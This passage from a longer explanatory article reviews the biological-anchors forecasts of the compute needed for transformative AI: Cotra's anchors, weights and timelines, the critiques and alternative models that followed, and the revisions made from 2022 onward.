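This gives a quarter at 1e24, half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. Cotra then rescaled each distribution so that its total probability was one. The lifetime anchor had lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon anchor about 10%, and the other four less than 5% each. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 1e27 to 1e28. She considered the lost probability when choosing the anchors' weights.

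At about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion in 2020. Cotra told Filan that somebody would almost certainly have paid $1 million, but that at $30 billion she could infer nothing from the lack of a buyer. A company would have needed good reason to believe that a run thousands of times larger than AlphaStar's would succeed, and few people were that confident in 2020. Filan also suggested that a developer who feared a catastrophe might choose not to build the system, but Cotra did not expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

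### How she chose the weights

Cotra first estimated how likely each of the larger anchors was to be enough compute for transformative AI. She put a 90% probability on evolution-scale compute or less being enough, mainly because AI training had already produced particular skills more efficiently than evolution had. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than evolution performed in one second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no cleverer than a primitive jellyfish. She left a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low, and thought one could defend 25% but not 50%.

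Cotra put an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor's compute estimate, or less, being enough, though she could understand someone who put the chance at one third. She called that anchor her "naive default" because it makes a fairly standard assumption about every input and involves no clever shortcuts.

The rest of the weighting depended on how well the shortcuts would work. If the natural horizon for meta-learning is several months, she found it quite plausible that the shortcuts would cut it by two or three orders of magnitude, to the medium band. Cutting it by five or six, to the short band, seemed harder. But several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, so she kept the short-horizon weight at 20%.

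| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% | 100% |

Cotra told Filan that the weights she gave the anchors were the most subjective part of the exercise. Most of her critics had disputed those weights, not the anchors themselves. Some thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, and others thought that transformative AI would take at least as much compute as evolution.

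### Reading a 50% interval off the weights

Treating each anchor's whole weight as if it sat at the anchor's median gives a simple estimate of the quartiles. The running total of the weights reaches 25% at 1e31 FLOP, passes 50% at 3e34 and passes 75% at 1e38. The middle 50% therefore runs from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, a factor of ten million.

This reading is rough because it treats each anchor as a point. In the report, each anchor is a broad distribution that overlaps heavily with its neighbours. The simplification also makes the lower quartile look more definite than it is. The first two weights add up to exactly 25%, so taking one percentage point from either would move the quartile from 1e31 to 3e33.

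Even so, the interval does not depend much on her exact weights. If the six anchors have equal weights and nothing is set aside for higher values, the quartiles are still 1e31 and 1e38, and the median falls between 3e33 and 3e34. If only the three horizon anchors are used, with equal weights, the quartiles are the same and the median is 3e34. She had run similar checks on the full model and told Filan that the median date hardly moved, although equal weights for all six anchors noticeably changed the probabilities for the first five to ten years. The interval is wide mainly because of uncertainty about horizon length, which separates the short-horizon median from the long-horizon one.

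The range used as an example earlier, 1e27 to 1e33 FLOP, covers only the lower part of her distribution. It includes two of the six medians, those of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a quarter of the weight.

### From the requirement to a date

To turn the requirement into dates, she needed forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She devoted much less effort to these.

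Cotra's model starts in 2025, when a dollar buys about 4e17 FLOP. The price of compute then halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's reasons. Prices had recently fallen more slowly than in earlier decades, but the older, faster trend had survived several changes of technology, and specialised chips or optical computing might bring further gains. Cotra considered the price forecasts the least robust numbers in the report, especially after 2040.

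She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, about a thousand times as much as AlphaStar's. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year. Epoch AI notes that she based the 1% ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

Each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit. She assumed more room for improvement where the requirement was larger:

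| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Median with 2020 algorithms | Median by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1e28 | 1e26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1e31 | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3e33 | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3e34 | 3e31 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1e38 | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1e41 | 1e36 |

According to Hadshar, she had spent very little time on these rates, which later proved too slow.

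In a simplified version of the calculation, $1 billion buys 4e26 FLOP in 2025. By 2040 a dollar buys 64 times as much and spending on the largest training run has risen to about $180 billion, so that run uses about 5e30 FLOP. The short-horizon median was 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so a twofold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes it affordable. The medium-horizon median would still be 3e31 FLOP, six times the largest affordable run, even if algorithms had improved by 2040 as much as Cotra thought they ever would. Simple extrapolation closes that gap in the mid-2040s, but it closes later in her model because progress slows as it approaches its limits.

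The full model gives similar dates. Hadshar reports that it gives a probability of about 8% that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI reports a 10% probability by 2031 and a median of 2052. Cotra rounded her own median for transformative AI to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and she thought a reasonable median could be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

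The probability rises more slowly in the later decades. It reaches 46% about 30 years after 2020, then takes another 50 years to reach 78%. By the mid-2040s, spending has hit its ceiling and grows only as fast as the economy, and hardware and algorithms are approaching their own limits. The remaining anchors, long horizon and evolution, require several orders of magnitude more compute than the medium-horizon one. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than the evolution anchor, so the probability for 2100 could not exceed 90%.

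The model leaves out the time training takes. Filan pointed out that a computer running at 1e20 FLOP/s would need about 300 years to perform 1e30 FLOP. Cotra answered that developers can process many data points in parallel. With 100 million data points, for example, they might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. She expected this to work for the anchors that need less compute but was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, where each step could last subjective years. For those anchors, transformative AI could arrive some time after the compute becomes affordable.

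## Can biology tell us how much compute is needed?

Cotra's range depends on the assumption that the amount of computation in brains, or over the course of evolution, is informative about how much an AI developer will need. Yudkowsky (2021) rejects this assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that both estimated the wrong quantity, so wider error bars won't help. Defenders of the anchors mostly answer that the biological totals are useful as rough limits, even if they can't be used to determine a likely value.

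### Watts and FLOP

Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

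Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist trying to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures its diameter, and extrapolates the growth of ships to estimate when one will be as big as the moon.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, who had estimated evolution's compute with Bostrom, defended forecasting compute. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the human labour applied to AI has grown by only a few. He argued that hardware therefore accounts for more of the progress, especially since researchers also use it to find and test better software. This is a good reason to forecast compute rather than watts, but it does not yet justify using biology to estimate how much compute is needed.

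Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that hardware could explain so much. She asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner did. With modern hardware, it could have cut the cost of that compute by well over a factor of 1,000. But he added that software looks much more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs can't reach it with more compute.

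The chess case shows a problem with the idea of a compute requirement "with 2020 algorithms". Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm keeps improving over a certain range of compute, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. If 2020 algorithms stop improving with more compute before they produce transformative AI, their requirement is astronomically large or does not exist, and dividing it by a yearly efficiency gain is meaningless.

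Yudkowsky makes a similar point by applying Cotra's assumption to the past. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute. He thinks this is plainly false, since in 2006 nobody could train networks of more than a few layers well. The example is a serious problem for converting algorithmic progress into compute at a steady rate over long periods, but it matters less over a few years in which the basic method stays the same.

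### Does brute force set an upper limit?

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky denies that the forecast requires AI to resemble a brain or use today's methods. He quotes Cotra's argument that once developers can afford to train a transformative model by brute force, somebody will either do so or find a cheaper way. The cost of brute force is then a soft upper limit on the cost of whichever method comes first.

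He doesn't expect anyone to use it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he describes a path that he finds more likely and that may not involve one giant training run. Useful narrow systems attract money and generate data, developers improve their designs, and eventually some combination of systems automates enough scientific work to transform the economy.

Yudkowsky answered that a compute-heavy method puts an upper limit on the compute needed only if the method works. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to improve the training. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But developers also changed how they train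 them, so nobody has tested the exact method Yudkowsky had in mind.

There is also some tension in Yudkowsky's position, because he calls the biological estimate both uninformative and too high. When the imagined Open Philanthropy points this out, he concedes that there is "some justice" in the complaint. He replies that we can learn very little from the estimate and that, separately, his own view of AI happens to imply earlier dates.

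He expects a lower requirement because knowledge accumulates. A developer with no idea how to design a mind would have to repeat evolution, at perhaps 1e43 operations. Gradient descent, the standard training method, had already lowered the estimate by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects later discoveries to lower it further, towards the computation of a single brain or below. He notes that neurons use about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum, so the brain is unlikely to be close to an ideal design. But this figure measures energy, and his own argument about watts implies that it is weak evidence about FLOP.

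Karnofsky accepts that a new approach might replace deep learning, the training of large, many-layered networks. He would not bet on it happening by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. He also would not bet that the first AGI will be more than 100 times as efficient as the brain. The disagreement here is about the speed of research, and counting neurons cannot resolve it.

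### How tight are the limits?

Karnofsky turned the idea of a limit into probabilities, along with the range of other people's answers that he could understand:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Answers he could understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers will be able to afford to train models ten times the size of the brain on extremely demanding tasks, and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if that were not enough. He usually takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but goes lower here because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. Cotra projects that by 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all the animals in history performed.

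These limits are loose, and they depend on forecasts of prices and spending as well as on biology. Karnofsky also says that the anchors give people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He finds them useful for countering the common belief that transformative AI is too remote to think about.

Shulman sets similar limits on the compute itself. Evolution produced intelligence, so the total compute it used mostly rules out extremely high requirements, provided that fossils and other evidence show that Earth was not just lucky. Engineers have advantages over evolution, so the probability should start to fall some way below that total. At the low end, a brain smaller than an insect's is unlikely to lead to AGI. Between these limits, he would concentrate probability in the years when spending on compute is rising fastest, because developers then cover the most orders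 of magnitude of compute per year. If hardware later stops improving, the probability for each year should fall.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's median of 2050 exactly fits "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that people he knew had read the same report and come away with 15 years or less. He also thinks "a few decades" may have been a good answer all along. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, he argues, Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he reads as 2010 to 2020, was impressive for a technology nobody knew how to build. Karnofsky admits that this only defends the anchors against guilt by association.

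### What do the six anchors add?

Matthew Barnett agreed that Cotra's approach was useful but doubted that anyone had learned much from it about when AI would arrive. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, he notes that her distribution gives meaningful probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. That distribution counts against the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI is centuries away. But Barnett already believed before 2020 that AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away, and his view was much the same after reading the report.

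A simple comparison largely supports him. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a human lifetime takes 1e24 FLOP and evolution took 1e41. The forecaster spreads 90% of the probability log-uniformly between these totals and, like Cotra, reserves 10% for anything higher. The second row treats each of Cotra's anchors as a point at its median, as before:

| Distribution | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
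| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two totals, log-uniform | 5e28 | 3e33 | 1.5e38 |
| Cotra's six anchors | 1e31 | 3e34 | 1e38 |

The upper quartile hardly changes, while the median rises by one order of magnitude and the lower quartile by a little more than two, so the extra work mainly makes low compute requirements less likely. That could greatly affect the chance of transformative AI in the next decade or two. But the shift comes mostly from Cotra's judgement that short horizons should get only 20% of the weight, and biology gives little direct support for that number.

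The anchors also overlap, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) objects that they rest on one fairly narrow estimate of the brain's speed. Alexander was similarly uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, the period that many other forecasters already favoured.

Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra gave single figures for the other inputs (the future price of compute, algorithmic progress and spending), so the final distribution of dates left out her uncertainty about them. He also thought she was too optimistic about prices, which had recently halved about every 3.5 years rather than every 2.5. Making both corrections moves the dates later and spreads them out. A reader of his comment pointed out that extra uncertainty thickens both tails, so on its own it should raise the probability of transformative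 AI by 2030 and the probability that it takes more than a century.

How far the dates move depends on which inputs change together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the anchors fragile because modest changes to the parameters can shift the dates by decades. But when Alexander changed the weights and assumed slower hardware progress, lower spending, slower economic growth and faster algorithmic progress all at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Faster algorithmic progress partly offset the other changes, so his test doesn't show that each input matters little alone.

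Barnett and Karnofsky later disagreed about how to describe the result. Karnofsky had written to the economist Tyler Cowen that every way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century. Barnett replied that Cotra's most conservative settings put the median right at 2100, so the statement was only barely true. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky stood by nearly all he had written and attributed most of the disagreement to the brevity of his email.

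Modellers have kept using the anchors despite these doubts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, takes its central training requirement of about 3e36 FLOP from Cotra's report, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41.

### Spreading probability between two limits

If biology supplies only limits, a forecaster still has to decide how to spread probability between them. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay argued that if 1e43 FLOP would be enough and 1e23 is not, a reasonable first guess is a 50% chance that 1e33 would be enough. This guess again uses a log-uniform distribution, which he thought worked for unknown quantities in general. He added that in computer science, finding a slow algorithm is often a sign that a much faster one exists, and a reduction from 1e40 steps to 1e30 seemed routine to him.

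A critic replied that the rule overstates the chance of success with small amounts of compute. The range covers 20 orders of magnitude, so the rule gives a developer who increases compute by four orders of magnitude a 20% chance of success. Yet brute-force evolution at 1e27 FLOP would be hopeless, the critic argued. Neural networks might succeed at that scale, but they work differently, so the critic saw no reason for their chances to depend on how much compute it would take to repeat evolution.

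The defender answered that the 20% covers any method, including ones nobody has thought of. He meant it as a starting point for somebody who knows only the two limits, and he would expect other evidence to change it. The critic's question about the upper limit has some force. If evolution's total were 1e50 instead of 1e43, the chance of success within the first four orders of magnitude would fall from 20% to about 15%, though nothing about neural networks had changed. Still, this is a small shift for an error of seven orders of magnitude.

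The alternative is a distribution that peaks around a particular amount of compute. This requires evidence for the peak. One candidate is Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, at 3e34 FLOP, but anyone who rejects her comparison with the brain has no obvious reason to put a peak there.

### Treating compute as repeated attempts

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of AGI without estimating how much compute a brain uses. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and learned each year only what inputs had gone into the field and that nobody had built AGI yet.

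Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Each year counts as a trial that could have produced AGI. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance from 2021 to 2036. But it also gives the pioneers of 1956 an absurd 50% chance of building AGI in their first year.

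He therefore chooses the chance of success on the first trial separately. If that chance is 1/X, and there have been n failures, his preferred version of the rule comes to:

probability of success in the next m trials = m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

For X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%. He favours an X from 100 to 1,000, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies that scientists have tried to build. The choice of X affects the answer more than any other input, and he calls it highly subjective.

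A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in the number of researcher-years or in the compute used to develop the largest AI systems. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so that more trials would fit into the years before 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
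| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He gives each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusts the weights for the failures so far. This gives about an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, though other assumptions he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%, far below the 78% probability in Cotra's model that the necessary compute will be affordable by then.

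With a log-uniform distribution over 20 orders of magnitude of compute, a developer has a one-in-twenty chance of success at the first. If the first ten fail, the chance at the next rises to one in ten, because the upper limit is getting closer. Davidson's model has no upper limit, so each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. If evolution's total compute really is a limit, biology contributes something important by implying that the search has to end. A forecaster who doubts that limit has more reason to follow Davidson, who presents his own figures as a starting point to adjust with other evidence.

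### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo tried to replace the biological upper limit with one based on engineering. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 if they suddenly had a trillion times as much compute, or about 1e35 FLOP for one project. He imagined five projects:

- OmegaStar is a vastly larger relative of AlphaStar that learns to play a huge variety of games.
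- Amp(GPT-7) is a giant language model, followed by an evolutionary search for programs that make the best use of it. Each stage takes about 1e34 FLOP.
- Crystal Nights repeats the evolution of intelligent animals in a simulation.
- Skunkworks searches for new technology by running enormous numbers of detailed engineering simulations.
- Neuromorph starts from a scan of a brain and uses artificial selection to fill in whatever the scan leaves out.

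Kokotajlo was 90% confident that 1e35 FLOP would be enough for something transformative. He later lowered this to 80%, mainly because language models might stop improving with scale and long horizons might prove unavoidable. He put Cotra's probability at about 50%.

He then argued that this high figure implies a substantial probability that much less compute would be enough. He thought somebody who is 80% sure that twelve more orders of magnitude are enough should be at least 50% sure about nine and perhaps 25% sure about six. Spreading the probability evenly across the twelve would give 60% and 40%. He considered much lower figures overconfident, because they would require putting most of the probability in the last few orders of magnitude before the twelfth. He expected transformative AI to arrive by 2030 if six were enough, and probably also if eight were.

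A published review of the post challenged the starting figure. The reviewer liked the question but complained that Kokotajlo had described how much compute each project would use without showing what it would achieve. For example, researchers could already have run a small version of Amp on GPT-3's budget, with 10,000 evaluations per run instead of 100 million. Nobody had shown that the small version was too small or that the large one was large enough. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results, but said he had mainly wanted to identify the disagreement that mattered most for dates. He said he was also wary of publishing a persuasive recipe for AGI, which was one reason he had written about twelve orders of magnitude instead of six.

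Another reader tested Neuromorph on a much simpler animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating each in realistic electrical detail takes about 1.2e6 FLOP/s, so 100 generations of 100 worms, each living for one day, would need:

302 × 1.2e6 × 86,400 × 10,000 ≈ 3e17 FLOP

This would have cost about $3. If the method works for humans, why had nobody used it to produce a convincing worm? Kokotajlo suggested that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each of their 302 neurons individually. The reader replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. Researchers had evolved a simulated worm with some lifelike behaviour in 2005, but neither man had checked how good it was. Kokotajlo became less confident in Neuromorph but still gave it a better than even chance.

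Other readers accepted the 80% but questioned what followed from it. One asked why knowing that a plan would work with a trillion dollars should make anyone more hopeful that it would work with a million. Kokotajlo compared the problem to estimating the steel needed for a bridge. Suppose you think a planned bridge could need anywhere from 100 to a billion tons, and then learn that the world's longest bridge took 450,000 tons. You would rule out the highest figures and spread their probability over all the lower ones, including 100 tons.

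But this is right only if the new information bears equally on all the remaining possibilities. A critic illustrated this with two coins. You score one point if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score two points if the second coin lands heads and three if the second lands tails. The probabilities of scoring one, two and three points are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then learn that the second coin landed heads, you can rule out three points. Spreading the lost probability in proportion would give one point a 67% chance, but the correct answer is still 50%, because the second coin doesn't affect the first.

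The critic thought that reaching transformative AI with only a few more orders of magnitude of compute would probably take a surprising breakthrough. In the critic's view, evidence that plain scaling works at 1e35 FLOP has little to do with whether such a breakthrough is coming, so it should hardly raise the probability of a very low requirement. Kokotajlo conceded that the evidence might not bear equally on every possibility, but he still thought his post should raise the probability of the lower orders of magnitude relative to the upper ones, because most of his reasons for thinking twelve would be enough applied almost as well to eleven or ten. The critic agreed that the lower range should gain some probability, but less than its proportional share.

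## How did later forecasters revise the 2020 range?

Cotra herself moved towards the lower part of her range in 2022. She brought her median date for transformative AI forward from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first three concern how much compute is needed.

### Cotra's lower bar

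In 2020, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in AI research and engineering would be enough. A model that could do that work would speed up AI development, and better models could then automate the rest of science. In her simplified example, researchers are ten years of work away from building an AI scientist, but AI developers that made progress ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

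Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be enough. Cotra also thought that AI research suits short training horizons. Models can learn from a huge amount of public code, and companies could add their private code and records of their engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is visible in the code itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it.

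This changed her view of meta-learning, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She had seen little evidence that a model could learn how to learn with less compute than she had estimated. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples, but a person would understand it immediately, so this is still a short-horizon skill. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, needed a couple of hours per game to learn basic facts such as which objects are deadly, and she thought a person would need a minute at most. But she no longer thought that the first transformative models had to learn new skills efficiently. Models that learn inefficiently but write familiar kinds of code could speed up the research that later produces efficient learners.

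She also added a lower-compute anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one second, compared with a typical 32 seconds in her short band, so the short-horizon median falls from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Developers could still train the model further by trial and error, as long as this took far less compute than the original training.

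The lower bar depends on coding models greatly speeding up AI research, and some readers of Cotra's update doubted that they would. One argued that researchers are often short of compute rather than labour. Cotra had moved her dates earlier partly because of surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, but this reader replied that the records on two of them, MATH (contest mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions), came from fairly simple methods and massive compute. Another reader expected AI to find small improvements to existing training methods but doubted that it would find a much better way to learn. If these readers are right, a coding model may need less compute than Cotra's original target but would not be transformative.

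The 2022 Chinchilla study of language models increased the compute requirement. Cotra had assumed that the need for data grows more slowly than the model, but the study found that data should grow in proportion to model size. If both rules give the same amount of data at GPT-3's size, the new one calls for about 4.4 times as much data for a model as large as Cotra's. The requirement rises because Cotra fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain. For a forecaster who fixes the level of performance instead, the study lowers the requirement because it showed how to train more efficiently.

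Several of her other changes affected the dates but not the compute requirement. For example, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. Correcting this moves the dates nearly as much as a tenfold cut in the requirement would, so her requirement fell by less than the ten-year shift in her median suggests. She still gave only about a 15% chance that somebody would train transformative AI for less than $10 billion.

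### Davidson's two thresholds

Davidson moved the target in the opposite direction. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he estimated how long AI will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can readily perform 20% of these tasks would take 1e32 FLOP, and training AI that can readily perform all of them would take 1e36 FLOP. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

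Davidson's figure of 1e36 is higher than Cotra's median mostly because he was estimating compute for AGI, which he thought would need more than transformative AI. He therefore raised her distribution by one order of magnitude, which moves her rough median from 3e34 to 3e35, already close to his figure. He also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%.

He had only weak evidence for the gap of four orders of magnitude between the two thresholds:

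- **Language models:** GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.
- **Brain size:** A person with a 10% larger brain scores about five IQ points higher. If that relationship held far beyond the human range, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. Training a model ten times as large might take 100 times as much compute, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
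- **Horizon length:** If the easiest 20% of tasks need ten-second horizons and the hardest need horizons of a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
- **Reorganising work:** Firms may find it hard to hand over only part of a job. AI might then have to be capable of nearly the whole job before it could readily do 20% of the work, so the gap would be smaller.

He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The extrapolation from brain size deserves little weight, because nobody has observed a person with a brain close to ten times the normal size.

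The gap matters because AI at the lower threshold would already be very valuable. Davidson estimates that it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. This would attract more investment, and the AI could do some of the research on chips and algorithms. If the requirement for full automation stays at 1e36 FLOP, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because the added investment and AI research begin at a lower level of compute. It also slows the transition from partial to full automation.

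Forecast dates can move a long way without any change in the compute requirement. Davidson's simulations give a median of 2043 for full automation, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model. He attributes the difference to AI speeding up its own development, higher spending on the largest training runs, and the use of extra compute to run the models. When he reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, the median date moved to about 2034.

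Developers can also replace some training compute with running compute. OpenAI found that picking the best of 100 generated answers to a mathematics problem improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Any developer with enough compute to train AGI would also have enough to run an enormous number of copies. Davidson therefore thinks that developers could train a weaker model and let it think for longer, which might reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. That would lower his central figure to between 1e33 and 1e35 FLOP. The training requirement therefore depends on how much compute developers will use to run the model, as well as on the algorithms available that year.

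### A faster brain that needs less data

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer, who led AI product development at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, estimate that the brain runs at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. They add about three orders of magnitude because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one cortical neuron. They add two more because a neuron, which can fire about 100 times a second, processes its inputs even when it does not fire. Counting only the signals it sends therefore misses most of this processing.

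In Cotra's formula, raising the model's speed from 1e16 to 1e21 FLOP/s would raise the training requirement by about nine orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this increase because they also reject her data requirements. They note that a person learns from a single lifetime, and they think the genome is too small to pass on the results of much more computation than that. At 1e21 FLOP/s, 30 years of learning takes about 1e30 FLOP.

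Their second estimate starts from a proposal by the chip company Cerebras to train a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. They calculate that this would take 8e26 FLOP, then multiply by three factors:

1. They multiply by 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than artificial ones.
2. They multiply by 10,000 because a person's senses take in far more data than GPT-3's training text contained.
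3. They multiply by ten because Cerebras assumed that a model could do without 90% of the connections, and they doubt that this is free.

The result is 8e34 FLOP. The starting figure may be too high, since 1,000 machines running at 5e15 FLOP/s for a year would perform only about 1.6e26 FLOP. Correcting it would lower the result by a factor of five, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP and think the upper part of that range is more likely.

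Most of this range is several orders of magnitude below Cotra's upper quartile, so an unusually high training requirement cannot explain why they put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at only 0.4%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They get 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. These include a 60% chance that researchers invent the necessary algorithms, 40% that AGI learns faster than people, 60% that companies build cheap and capable robots, and 46% that they produce enough chips and electricity.

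Their estimate of the brain mainly affects a different step, the 16% chance that running AGI costs less than $25 an hour. At 2023 prices, a computer as fast as their estimate of the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They allow for AGI that needs far more or far less computation than a brain, and divide the possible speeds into ten equally likely bands. Each tenfold improvement in the cost of chips makes one more band affordable:

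| Improvement in chips by 2043 | Probability | Chance that AGI is then affordable | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 times | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 times | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

The contributions add up to about 16%. If cheap running costs were certain, multiplying the probabilities of the other nine steps would still give only 2.5%. Most of their scepticism therefore comes from the number of steps and the demanding definition.

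One critic objected that AGI could arrive without some of the steps. For instance, AI might automate research first and then solve the remaining problems in robotics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities are conditional and so already account for progress on one step making later ones easier. This answers the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't show that every step is necessary.

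The critic also thought their figure for the brain conflicted with experience, because it implies that matching human vision should take millions of times more compute than anyone had used. Yet AI already performed as well as people on many measurable visual tasks. They answered that AI need not simulate neurons precisely. They are nearly certain that if cheap AGI exists by 2043, it will need far less computation than they attribute to the brain. If its training also took a thousandth of the compute they estimate, their range would fall to between 1e27 and 1e32 FLOP.

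### Putting the estimates in the same algorithm year

The economic model *GATE* takes its central requirement of 3e36 FLOP from Cotra's report, but appears not to adjust it for algorithmic progress since 2020. Cotra's figure assumes 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* measures algorithmic efficiency relative to the start of 2025. At the rate *GATE* cites for language models, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, five years of progress would lower the requirement to about 3e34 FLOP.

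The table converts the estimates to 2026 algorithms at two rates. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at 200%. Over six years, efficiency grows about 5-fold at the first rate and 729-fold at the second. For comparison, the table also includes Barnett's later estimate of 1e32 FLOP, which he derived from scaling laws.

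| Forecast | Algorithm year | Central value (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | In 2026, at 30% a year | In 2026, at 200% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2020 | 3e34 | 1e31 to 1e38 | 6e33 | 4e31 |
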